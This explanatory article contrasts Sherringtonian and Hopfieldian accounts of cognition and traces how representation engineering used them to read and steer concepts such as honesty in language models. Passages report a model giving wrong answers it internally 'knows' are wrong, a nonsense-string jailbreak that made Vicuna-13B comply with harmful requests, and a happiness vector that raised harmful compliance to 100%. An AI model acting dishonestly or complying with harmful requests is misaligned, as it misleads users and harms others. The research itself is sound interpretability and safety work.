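# Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian views of cognition as templates for interpreting neural networks

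## What are the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views?

The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views are two accounts of how brain activity explains cognition, such as remembering, deciding and planning. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition in terms of specific neurons, their connections and the signals that pass along them. The Hopfieldian view explains it in terms of spaces of activity formed by whole populations of neurons, and how the brain's state moves through those spaces. David Barack and John Krakauer drew the contrast in 2021 and argued for the Hopfieldian view. They named the views after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who analysed reflexes around 1900, and the physicist John Hopfield, who in 1982 described a network of simple neurons that works as a memory.

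"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" (2023) used the contrast to argue for studying AI systems from the top down. The paper introduced representation engineering, a set of methods for reading and changing high-level concepts in a neural network through its internal activity. How well the contrast supports this argument depends on what the two views claim, which the common summary, single neurons versus many neurons, gets wrong.

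### Firing rates, state spaces and manifolds

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Signals pass between neurons at junctions called synapses. The strength of a synapse determines how much activity in one neuron raises or lowers activity in the next. Many neurons respond more to some stimuli than to others. For example, a neuron in the visual cortex might fire fast when a dot drifts to the right and slowly when it drifts to the left. A plot of its firing rate against the direction of motion is called its tuning curve. According to Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, physiologists have mostly studied cognition this way over the last fifty years, one neuron at a time.

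Suppose an experimenter records three neurons at once, and at one moment they fire at 12, 30 and 5 spikes per second. These rates are the coordinates of a point in the state space, which has one axis per neuron. The point is the state of the population. As the animal reaches for something, the firing rates change and the point traces a path, or trajectory. With three hundred neurons the space has three hundred axes, too many to draw, but distance and direction are still defined.

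Moving to the Hopfieldian view can suggest new measurements. In the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, the direction of the state vector encodes which object the animal sees. Ebitz and Hayden report that the vector's length predicts how well the animal will later remember the object. A physiologist studying one cell at a time would probably not think to compute this length, because it reflects activity across all the cells, regardless of each cell's tuning.

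Neurons influence one another, so their firing rates rise and fall together and the population's activity occupies only part of its state space, called the neural manifold. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay defending the idea, sets three conditions: activity stays on a surface, the surface is smooth, and the surface has fewer intrinsic dimensions than the population has neurons.

The essay explains the last condition using a bowl in the three-neuron space. No flat plane contains the bowl, so its embedding dimensionality is three. But a bowl is a bent sheet, and two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimensionality is two. A neuroscientist who calls population activity "low-dimensional" could mean either number. The most common tool, principal component analysis, finds the straight directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. In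 a three-neuron example from Ebitz and Hayden, the best single direction captures 73% of the variation and the best two capture 93%, so projecting the activity onto a plane loses little, though it would lose much more for a deep bowl.

### What each view cites

Barack and Krakauer explain the two views using vision scientist David Marr's three levels for analysing any system that processes information. The top level, which Marr called computational and Barack and Krakauer prefer to call "ecological", describes the problem the organism has to solve, and why. The algorithmic level describes the system's representations, the operations it performs on them and the order of those operations. A brain and a computer could share an algorithm. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. The two views differ at the algorithmic and implementational levels.

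A Sherringtonian algorithm is a network of nodes with weighted connections. Each node takes in signals, transforms them and sends the result on. One of Barack and Krakauer's examples is the half-centre model, in which inhibitory cells link the neurons for a flexor muscle to those for the opposing extensor, so that activity on one side suppresses the other. Another is the canonical cortical microcircuit, first proposed in the 1970s, in which input arrives at layer 4 of the cortex, passes to layers 2 and 3 and then to layers 5 and 6. Its proponents hoped this one pattern would explain the full variety of cortical activity. At the implementational level, a Sherringtonian describes the actual neurons, their neurotransmitters and the molecules at work inside them. The view does not require this biological detail, however, and a diagram of nodes can leave out cell types and chemistry as long as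 it shows which nodes connect to which.

A Hopfieldian algorithm starts from a representational space, whose axes are the ways the represented things can vary. A representation is a region of this space, typically a basin of attraction, which is a set of starting points from which activity moves to the same end state, the attractor. Computation is movement within a space or a transformation from one space to another. Barack and Krakauer give the toy example of an eye and an arm. One space holds positions in retinal coordinates, a second has the angles of the upper arm and forearm as its axes, and the computation deforms the first into the second. At the implementational level, Hopfieldians describe the joint activity of many neurons and the manifold within their state space. Neurons make up this space, but the explanation need not include a list of them or of their connections.

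### First-level and second-level explainers

Both kinds of description can be true of the same piece of brain. Barack and Krakauer explain where the two views disagree by distinguishing levels of explanation, which differ from Marr's levels. They use a broken window as an example.

Suppose a window broke because a hard ball hit it at a certain speed and the glass was brittle. These facts are first-level explainers, since they directly answer why the window broke. The way somebody threw the ball explains its speed, and the molecular structure of the glass explains its brittleness, so the throw and the molecular structure are second-level explainers of the breakage. The physiology of throwing explains the throw in turn, and so on through further levels. Explaining a first-level fact does not make something a first-level explainer of the breakage, but second-level explainers are still needed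 because the first-level facts would go unexplained without them.

Sherringtonians treat individual neurons and their detailed connections as the first-level explainers of cognition. Hopfieldians give that role to properties of neural spaces, and use neurons and synapses at a second level to explain why the spaces have those properties. Two researchers could therefore agree about every spike and synapse in a brain region and still disagree about which view is right. So part of the dispute is about what makes an explanation good, which recordings alone can't settle. Ranking explainers also calls for some caution, because the rankings seem to depend in part on what the person asking wants to know. When a ball breaks a window, for example, a parent who asks why it broke may mainly want to hear who threw the ball.

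### One experiment, told twice

A well-known experiment on perceptual decisions illustrates the two styles. A monkey fixes its gaze on a central point. Two targets appear, followed by a cloud of dots. Most of the dots move at random, while a fraction drift together in one direction. The monkey reports that direction by moving its eyes to the corresponding target. The task is harder when a smaller fraction of the dots drift together.

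The Sherringtonian telling is a chain. Cells in area MT, a region of the visual cortex, are tuned to the speed and direction of motion, so their firing rates carry a noisy measure of the evidence. They project to the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, where firing climbs while the monkey watches the dots and peaks just before the eye movement. In the model that Barack and Krakauer use, an LIP cell for the rightward choice receives the difference between the MT cells tuned to rightward motion and those tuned to leftward motion, and sums it over time:

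$$R(t) = b + \int_0^t \left[m_{\text{right}}(s) - m_{\text{left}}(s)\right] ds$$

Here $m_{\text{right}}$ and $m_{\text{left}}$ are the firing rates of the two groups of MT cells and $b$ is a baseline; the real cells add noise. An LIP cell for the leftward choice does the same with the sign reversed, and the first cell to reach a threshold determines the choice. Particular cells carry out each step. Swapping the connections from the two groups of MT cells would make the model choose the wrong target.

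In the Hopfieldian view, the same MT cell is one axis among many, and its firing matters because it helps determine the state of the population. The position of that state represents the speed and direction of the dots. In LIP, individual cells respond in diverse ways and many show no steady accumulation of evidence, but the accumulation appears when researchers combine their activity. In a similar task, researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex and projected the activity onto two axes, one for the choice and one for the motion. Stronger motion moved the population's trajectory further along the motion axis, and the build-up of evidence was visible in this low-dimensional projection.

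Ebitz and Hayden observe that a left-or-right decision of this kind needs only a one-dimensional manifold, with perhaps a second dimension to track whether the signal to respond has come. Barack and Krakauer illustrate the contrast between the two views by noting that recording a different sample of neurons from the same population should give the same trajectory, whereas the Sherringtonian chain refers to particular cells and their connections.

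Later experiments challenged the findings about LIP on which the chain relies, though Barack and Krakauer present the chain only as an illustration of a style of explanation. The population explanation can leave the mechanism undetermined. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted dynamical models to prefrontal activity in monkeys that had to integrate sensory inputs differently depending on context. Models in which the interactions within the prefrontal population changed with context performed as well as models in which the incoming signals changed slightly instead.

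### What counts as a representation

Barack and Krakauer define cognition as computation over representations that yields behaviour, so their definition depends heavily on what "representation" means. Neuroscientists commonly use the word for any neural signal that carries information and guides behaviour. Ebitz and Hayden accept a loose usage, but warn that decoding information from neural activity does not reveal the activity's function. For example, researchers can decode the value of an option from activity in many brain regions, but that activity may be a by-product of the computations that produce a choice.

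Barack and Krakauer propose a stricter notion of representation. A representation has content, meaning that it is about something. It can be wrong, as a belief can be false or a plan can fail, and it can occur without its usual cause. It combines with other representations in systematic ways, and the system itself produces it and uses it to generate behaviour.

The requirement that a representation can occur without its usual cause excludes the most candidates, including any sensorimotor state that only its own stimulus can trigger. When a monkey looks at a picture of an airplane, activity in its inferotemporal cortex correlates with the category of the picture. This correlation does not establish that the activity represents airplanes, because the picture is there to cause it. The same state would have to recur with no airplane in view, as when a person plans a trip or talks about last summer's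 holiday. Barack and Krakauer allow that the inferotemporal cortex may contain representations in this sense, but they think the evidence remains to be gathered.

Their best example of a representation comes from movement planning. Before an arm movement, activity in the motor areas of the cortex follows a trajectory to a region of state space that determines the target and shape of the reach. Similar movements have similar trajectories. The plan qualifies as a representation because the same states occur in different sensory contexts, the motor system uses them, and they are sensitive to error. The rotating pattern of activity that then drives the arm does not qualify. The same standard applies to Hopfieldian claims, so being able to decode a variable from a region of state space does not by itself make that region a representation of the variable in the strict sense.

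### Where the names come from

Sherrington studied the structure and function of the nervous system. Tansey (2008), in *Working with C. S. Sherrington, 1918–24*, credits him with the word "synapse", the discovery that the excitation of one set of muscles goes together with the inhibition of the opposing set, and the analysis of the reflex arc, which he summarised in a 1906 book. He was also a major proponent of the neuron doctrine, which holds that the nervous system consists of separate cells. His support for it drew on the work of the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, as De Carlos and Molnár (2019) describe in *Cajal's Interactions with Sherrington and the Croonian Lecture*. According to *Blue plaque review series*, a review of the life and work of the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown, Sherrington thought that movement originates in reflexes and that even a purposeful sequence of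 actions could count as a chain of them.

The view that bears his name extends this treatment from reflexes to thought, and Sherrington probably would not have accepted it. In a passage from his 1906 book, quoted in IBRO's *The History of Reflexes Part 2* (2018), he called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable fiction", reasoning that all parts of the nervous system connect with one another and none reacts in isolation. In *Man on his Nature* (1940), he described neurons as working in groups, as a "million-fold democracy" without central control.

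The modern neuron doctrine owes more to Horace Barlow, a physiologist of vision. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he proposed five principles, which he called dogmas. One is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which represents a pattern of events about as complex as those a word can name. His first dogma, however, is that understanding nervous function requires looking at how cells interact, because behaviour depends on the organised pattern of these interactions.

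On the population side, Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the brain works with cell assemblies, groups of neurons that become active together because joint activity has strengthened the synapses between them. Barack and Krakauer point out that cell assemblies can also fit the Sherringtonian view, since specific connections hold each assembly together.

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) treated memory as a collective property of many interconnected cells. Each state of the whole network is a point in state space, and the stored memories are stable points to which activity flows from nearby. Given a fragment of a bibliographic reference, even with an author's name misspelt, such a memory would settle on the complete reference. Hopfield looked for properties that would survive changes in the details of the model, and he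 concluded that the computation arises "from simple properties of many cells rather than circuitry". The memories are nevertheless stored in the connection strengths. When he kept only the sign of each strength, the network still worked, though it held fewer memories. Hopfield's network shows the division of labour that Barack and Krakauer have in mind, in which stable points explain the recall and are themselves explained by the connections.

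### Both views accept populations

A charitable Sherringtonian holds that individual cells together with their interconnections explain cognition, which is close to Barlow's first dogma. The history above makes it easy to read the contrast with the Hopfieldian view as one between single neurons and populations. Barack and Krakauer rejected that reading in 2021, pointing out that nobody ever believed that one cell in the retina captures a visual scene. Yet the abstract of a session at the 2023 conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN), *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, describes the Sherringtonian side as dealing in "the actions of single neurons", although the session's organisers and speakers included both Barack and Krakauer.

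Such a Sherringtonian can accept population codes, provided that each neuron's role comes from its own properties and its place in the circuit. They can also accept low-dimensional dynamics, as long as the circuitry that produces them is the first-level explainer. Ebitz and Hayden define the population doctrine as the belief that the population is the fundamental unit of computation. Someone could hold that belief and still insist that the explanation lies in the wiring within the population, so the doctrine does not by itself make someone a Hopfieldian.

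Hopfieldians can accept that some single neurons have striking responses. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Although these cells seem to support the Sherringtonian view, Hopfieldians explain them as a result of the neural space that a population develops when it learns to track position. A single cell may then offer a clue to what the population represents, but its explanatory power comes from being part of that population. Hopfieldians treat the wiring between brain areas in the same way. It helps explain the dynamics in each area, and the dynamics explain cognition. The Transmitter's essay on manifolds takes a similar position. It calls the choice between manifolds and single neurons a "false dichotomy" and describes the neuron as a fundamental computational unit, but it places the processes that guide behaviour at the level of the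 population.

The remaining dispute is whether the specific connections are first-level explainers, so a population-level finding does not refute the Sherringtonian view merely because it involves many cells. Barack and Krakauer concede that such a finding counts against the view only if attempts to explain it by local circuits fail.

### The same vocabulary in a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, processes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds to it. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at one position, compares it with "key" vectors at other positions, and adds up the "value" vectors from those positions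 in proportion to the match. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, a 2020 paper, identifies this operation with the update rule of a Hopfield network. The rest of the layer consists of MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream at one position, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream at that position.

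The residual stream at one position is a vector, or a point in a state space with one axis per entry. A direction in that space is a fixed vector, and one can measure how far the state extends along it. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model encodes in its activations, often as a direction. If there is a direction for French, French text moves the state further along it than English text does.

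A Sherringtonian account of one of the model's abilities would name particular heads and MLP neurons, and the weights through which each affects the next. A Hopfieldian account would describe regions and directions in the residual stream and the path the state takes from layer to layer. The weights would still explain that path, but at a lower level of description.

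## How did representation engineering adopt the Hopfieldian view?

To find out whether a language model is lying, a researcher could look for the attention heads and neurons that produce the lie, or for a direction in the residual stream that tracks honesty. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for the direction and justified this choice with Barack and Krakauer's contrast between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views.

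### The argument

Their argument has five steps, the fourth of which they leave unstated:

1. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts and the causal connections between them, explains networks by neurons and circuits. In this it matches the Sherringtonian view.
2. The Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms in the brain but has struggled with more complex phenomena.
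3. The Hopfieldian view has shown more promise for higher-level cognition.
4. An approach that works better for complex cognition in brains will probably also work better for complex behaviour in artificial networks.
5. So research on the transparency of AI systems should centre on representations and abstract away from lower-level mechanisms.

For steps 2 and 3, Zou and colleagues rely on Barack and Krakauer, who were arguing for the Hopfieldian view. Without step 4, the neuroscience could inspire research on AI but would not be evidence about it. Zou and colleagues also offer some evidence from artificial networks, chiefly that many keep working after researchers remove whole layers, and make the practical point that finding circuits takes a lot of manual effort.

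Zou and colleagues also appeal to physics, citing P. W. Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972), which argued that complex phenomena cannot simply be explained from the bottom up. They conclude that researchers need units of analysis suited to the level of the phenomenon. They note that one could in principle understand a computer program from its assembly code, or human psychology from neurotransmitters, but that doing so isn't necessarily useful.

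This is a good reason to look for higher-level descriptions, but a weaker reason to prefer representational spaces to circuits. A circuit has many parts, and the way they are connected can explain behavior that no single part produces. For example, recall is a property of Hopfield's network as a whole, and the connection strengths explain it.

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than step 5. They call mechanisms "flawed for understanding complex systems", but end by recommending research from both directions, with "staircases" between the bottom and the top.

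### Was there no analogue in machine learning?

Zou and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". They knew about Hopfield networks, which they distinguish from the view in the same passage. But the earlier work they cite makes their claim that there was no analogue hard to accept.

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors tracks meaning, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Other researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from the activations in one layer. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes these as directions in a network's internal space that correspond to concepts people can interpret.

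Control also had precedents. Earlier in 2023, one group had edited activations to make a model's answers more truthful, and another had steered a model by adding the difference between its activations on two prompts. A third had edited a model's internal record of an Othello board, which changed how it played.

All this work looked for meaning in patterns of activity across many units and did not need an account of how those units were connected. In 2023, Zou and colleagues added the neuroscientific argument and a common procedure, which they applied to many safety-relevant concepts in large language models. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that researchers had rarely used concept activation vectors in such models.

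Probes and concept vectors find directions and ignore how the state moves, which could be seen as a reason not to call them properly Hopfieldian. The same reason would apply to most of the methods that Zou and colleagues introduced.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

Their main technique for reading representations is Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which they liken to brain imaging. To find a direction for honesty, a researcher would proceed as follows:

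1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in honesty and in little else. Zou and colleagues told a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and followed both instructions with the same statement.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations at a chosen layer. For a behaviour such as honesty, LAT records them at each token of the response. For a concept such as happiness, the prompt asks how much happiness a scenario contains, and LAT records the last token before the answer.
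3. Subtract one member of each pair from the other, scale every difference to length one, and apply principal component analysis to the differences. The first component is the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.
4. Score new text by the dot product of its activations with the reading vector, which measures how far the state extends in that direction.

Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because the third step needs no labels, but they use some labelled examples to decide which end of the vector means "honest" and which layer to read.

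Suppose a layer had only two units, and the researcher recorded these states for two statements:

| Statement | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt | Difference | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |

Principal component analysis subtracts the average of the data and then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation. Here the average is (0.7, 0.7), which is what the two differences have in common. Subtracting it would leave variation along (−0.71, 0.71), which does not separate the honest states from the dishonest ones. For behaviours, LAT avoids this by reversing the sign of every second difference. The second becomes (−0.8, −0.6), and the line through the two points gives the reading vector $v = (0.71, 0.71)$.

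On this vector the honest states score 7.8 and 7.1, and the dishonest states score 2.8 and 2.1. A new state at (4, 1) scores 3.5, which is closer to the dishonest group. (The full method also normalises the states before scoring them.)

The simplest form of control adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

With $c = 4$, the state (4, 1) moves to (6.8, 3.8) and its score rises from 3.5 to 7.5. The score rises by exactly 4 because $v$ has length one. Whether the model then writes more honest text depends on how the later layers use that direction, so researchers have to test it by experiment. They can also remove the direction by subtracting the state's whole component along $v$. This moves (4, 1) to (1.5, −1.5), which scores zero.

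Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish four tests of a direction: whether it predicts the concept, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it harms performance, and whether restoring it repairs the harm. They ran the first three on directions for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is, in the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, found the direction that best predicted which of two scenarios was better. Yet strengthening or suppressing that direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Ebitz and Hayden warned that decoding a variable from brain activity does not reveal what the activity does, and this evidently applies to language models too.

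### The honesty result

The best-known result in the paper concerns TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used its multiple-choice version, in which the standard method takes the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. LLaMA-2-Chat did badly, with the 13-billion-parameter version getting 35.9% right and the 70-billion-parameter version only 29.9%.

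When they instead used LAT to score each answer for truthfulness, the larger model got between 65.9% and 69.8% right, depending on which examples they used to find the direction. They inferred that the model often gives a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, which they called dishonesty.

The result supports the weaker conclusion that the activations carry information about which answer is true and that the standard method does not use it. Judging whether an answer is true differs from judging how likely it is as text. Asking the larger model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised its accuracy to 59.2%, so much of the information was available without examining the activations.

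Zou and colleagues then tried to make the models answer more truthfully under the standard method. They compared four forms of control:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition (an earlier method, adapted) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuned adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

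The reading vector came from general instructions paired with "Give a truthful answer" or "Give an untruthful answer", not from TruthfulQA questions. The adapters are small weight matrices added to the model and trained to reproduce the effect of such vectors. A contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations on the same question under the two prompts, so it changes with every question. Using it more than triples the computation.

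Zou and colleagues report that the contrast vector's gain of 18.1 points beat all earlier methods and brought the 13-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4's accuracy. The reading vector, the closest of these methods to a single direction for honesty, added 6.5 points to the larger model's accuracy and 3.1 to the smaller model's. The 18.1-point gain is therefore weaker evidence for a single honesty direction than it first appears.

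An experiment on harmful requests gives a better reason to look at representations. A string of nonsense characters got Vicuna-13B, another open model, to comply with most harmful instructions. Yet a LAT direction for harmfulness still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. The outputs alone would have suggested that the model no longer registered the harm. Amplifying whichever way the model's internal state already leaned along that direction raised the refusal rate under this attack from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions the model followed fell from 98% to 92%.

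### What was taken and what was dropped

Zou and colleagues took from Barack and Krakauer the contrast between the Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian views, its placement on Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels, and the priority of representations over neurons. They mostly left out the movements within spaces and the transformations between them, which make the Hopfieldian view an account of computation. LAT finds a direction in each layer, so it can locate honesty in the state space, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an honest or dishonest answer.

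One figure plots the path of the model's activity as it reads scenarios of high and low utility, and the paths separate. Zou and colleagues present this figure as an illustration. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that they mainly analysed subspaces, and they leave trajectories, manifolds and state spaces to future work.

Zou and colleagues also use "representation" more loosely than Barack and Krakauer, whose strict notion requires, among other things, that representations combine systematically. In one experiment relevant to this requirement, Zou and colleagues extracted directions for utility, probability and risk, calculated expected loss from the first two, and found that it correlated with the risk score. Because they did this calculation outside the model, the correlation shows that the three scores are consistent, but not that the model itself combines the representations.

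### Reasoning as movement between spaces

Two papers from 2024 applied the Hopfieldian view to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt either includes an instruction such as "let's think step by step" or gives worked examples.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Hopfieldian View-based Interpretation for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treated the instruction or the examples as a stimulus and used LAT to find the direction it activates. They added this direction to the last ten layers as the model reasoned. Across three models and seven datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, average accuracy rose by between 0.04 and 3.81 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of prompt. Some individual results fell, such as Mistral-7B's accuracy at tracking coin flips, which dropped from 50.80% to 48.95%.

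The group's second paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), emphasizes movement more than the first and describes reasoning as movement between representation spaces. To find a space, the group compared a model's activations with and without the step-by-step stimulus, usually on 128 questions, and kept only the first principal component of the differences. Each "space" is therefore a single line in one layer. They left attractors and state space to future work.

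They used these lines to look for errors in reasoning. Their method feeds the model its own answer one token at a time, takes the dot product of each state with the line's direction, and subtracts a threshold. If the result is below zero, the method flags the token as a possible error, on the grounds that the state has moved far from the space. In one example, it flagged the point where the model confused hours with minutes.

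However, a dot product measures how far a state extends in the direction of a line, not its distance from that line. With the vector $v$ from the example above, the state (1, 1) lies on the line and scores 1.4, whereas (9, 1) lies well off it and scores 7.1. The method therefore detects states that extend only a short way in the chosen direction. This may still help find errors, but it does not measure movement between spaces.

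Their other method, Representation-of-Thought, adds the direction to the model's last five layers. This tests the explanation, because if the direction captured what the step-by-step instruction contributes, adding it should bring a similar benefit. On the coin-flip task, Llama-3-8B got 68.90% right with the plain question, 90.45% with the instruction and 76.35% with Representation-of-Thought, so the method produced about a third of the instruction's gain. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the three scores were close, at 73.31%, 74.45% and 74.83%.

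Representation-of-Thought made accuracy less sensitive to the wording of the instruction in most cases. On the arithmetic problems, the summed differences in Llama-3's accuracy across three wordings fell from 33.36 to 2.58 points, but on the coin-flip task they rose from 13.80 to 16.40. Some of the added stability may be due to a weak intervention, since a method that barely changes a model's answers will also vary little with the wording.

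### Later evaluations

Research on representation engineering grew quickly. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, drew on more than 130 papers and counted over 100 released in a single year. The field they describe is broader than LAT. Some methods search for a change in the activations that produces a desired output, and others first learn a large set of features and then pick out the relevant one.

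Wehner and colleagues report that representation engineering tends to control behaviour more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning, usually with little damage to a model's other abilities. They also call for benchmarks that compare methods thoroughly. But on one such benchmark, *AxBench* by Wu and colleagues (2025), prompting steered the behaviour of two of Google's Gemma 2 models better than every representation-based method tested. The results were better for reading, as simple representation-based methods did best at detecting concepts.

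Bartoszcze and colleagues trace some of the difficulties to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces. They find much better support for the weak version, that some features are linear, than for the strong version, that all features are. If a concept lay along a curved manifold, like the bowl in the three-neuron example, a single direction would describe it poorly.

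Another problem is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. Moving the network's state along one direction can then change other features too. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that adding a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%. They compared this to people being more compliant in a good mood, but overlapping directions could also produce such an effect.

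For practical use, Wehner and colleagues want methods that are more reliable, better at controlling several concepts at once, and able to keep working on unfamiliar inputs and in long outputs. They also suggest research on topics such as non-linear representations, interactions between layers, and trajectories over time. These topics are close to the parts of the Hopfieldian view that Zou and colleagues left to future work.

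## Why would cognition need population spaces rather than circuits?

Zou and colleagues relied on Barack and Krakauer for the claim that the Hopfieldian view explains complex cognition better than the Sherringtonian view does. Barack and Krakauer argue for this using the logical operation exclusive-or, errors in a memory task, the content of representations, and the range of systems each view can describe. A Sherringtonian can answer each argument, and Barack and Krakauer give some of the answers themselves.

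### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Tasks whose rules change with context often have this form. Suppose a monkey must release a bar for a red light under one rule and for a green light under another. Let $x$ be 1 when the light is red and 0 when it is green, and let $y$ be 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The monkey should release the bar when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1.

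A simple model neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. On a graph of $x$ against $y$, it fires for every point on one side of a straight line. The two "release" cases lie at opposite corners of a square, and the two "hold" cases at the other corners. The point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the release corners and also between the hold corners. A line that separated the cases would need this point on both sides, so no such line exists.

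Adding a third axis solves the problem. Suppose another neuron fires only when both inputs are on, so that its activity is the product $xy$:

| $x$ | $y$ | $xy$ | $x + y - 2xy$ | Release the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A readout neuron with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5 now gets all four cases right. The product moves one corner of the square into a third dimension, so a flat plane can separate the two groups. A Hopfieldian would say that the monkey can do the task because its neural space has enough dimensions.

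The problem comes from a critique of perceptrons, early artificial networks built from simple units like this one. Barack and Krakauer report that it became one of the main motivations for the Hopfieldian view, but they doubt that it rules out single neurons. In their counterexample, neuron A connects to neuron C with a weight of −1, and neuron B connects to C with a weight of +1. C fires if the absolute value of its total input is above 0.5. It fires when only A or only B is active, because the absolute value is then 1, but not when both are active, because the inputs cancel. Taking the absolute value is a non-linear operation, and the Sherringtonian view does not limit neurons to linear operations.

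Real neurons may be able to compute exclusive-or in their dendrites, the branches on which they receive most of their input. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon et al. (2020) recorded from dendrites in human cortical tissue outside the body. They found a calcium-driven spike that was largest when the input just reached threshold and smaller when the input was stronger. Such a dendrite could respond to either of two inputs but not to both, because the combined input would be too strong. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the exclusive-or result comes from a detailed computer model of the cell that Gidon et al. used alongside their recordings. Matthew Larkum, who took part in the work, said in a remark reprinted by the neuroscience centre ECN Berlin that the researchers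 still lacked information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. In *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) concluded from simpler model neurons that this kind of computation may not even require dendritic spikes.

Barack and Krakauer accept that dedicated neurons could handle some exclusive-or problems, but they object that every such problem would need its own circuit, which would turn the brain into a giant look-up table. A population with enough dimensions can reuse the same neurons and change only the readout weights. In the example above, a readout of $x$ and $y$ alone can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of the two inputs, and one that also receives $xy$ can compute all 16.

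However, the solution in the table is itself a circuit. The neuron for $xy$ receives connections from both inputs, and the readout receives connections from all three neurons. If the weight of −2 became 0, the monkey would wrongly release the bar when both inputs were on. One could explain the monkey's success by the third dimension or by these connections, and both explanations would describe the same few neurons. The exclusive-or problem is therefore a good reason to expect non-linear mixing of inputs in the brain, but it doesn't settle whether the space or the wiring is the first-level explainer.

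### Mixed selectivity and errors in a memory task

Barack and Krakauer's prime example of a Hopfieldian explanation is a study of memory by Rigotti and colleagues (2013). It concerns mixed selectivity, the response of a single neuron to a combination of several task variables. With two variables that each take the values 0 and 1, one can write a neuron's firing rate as

$$r = r_0 + ax + by + cxy$$

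A neuron has pure selectivity if only $a$ or only $b$ is non-zero, and linear mixed selectivity if both are non-zero but $c$ is zero. The response of a neuron with linear mixed selectivity is a sum of separate effects, so it adds no new dimension to a population that already encodes $x$ and $y$. A neuron has non-linear mixed selectivity if $c$ is non-zero, and such neurons provide the third axis in the exclusive-or example.

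Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in succession, the first from a set of four and the second from the remaining three, and had to remember both objects and their order. After a delay, the monkey did one of two tasks. In the recognition task, it released a bar when it saw the same objects in the same order. In the recall task, it had to look at the two objects in the correct order in a display of three. The two objects and the task gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

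Many neurons responded to odd combinations of conditions. One fired mostly for objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C. To test whether such neurons carry useful information, Rigotti and colleagues added noise that made each neuron's average response the same in both tasks, so analyzing these averages one neuron at a time could not identify the task. A decoder that read the whole population still could, and its accuracy increased as the trial progressed.

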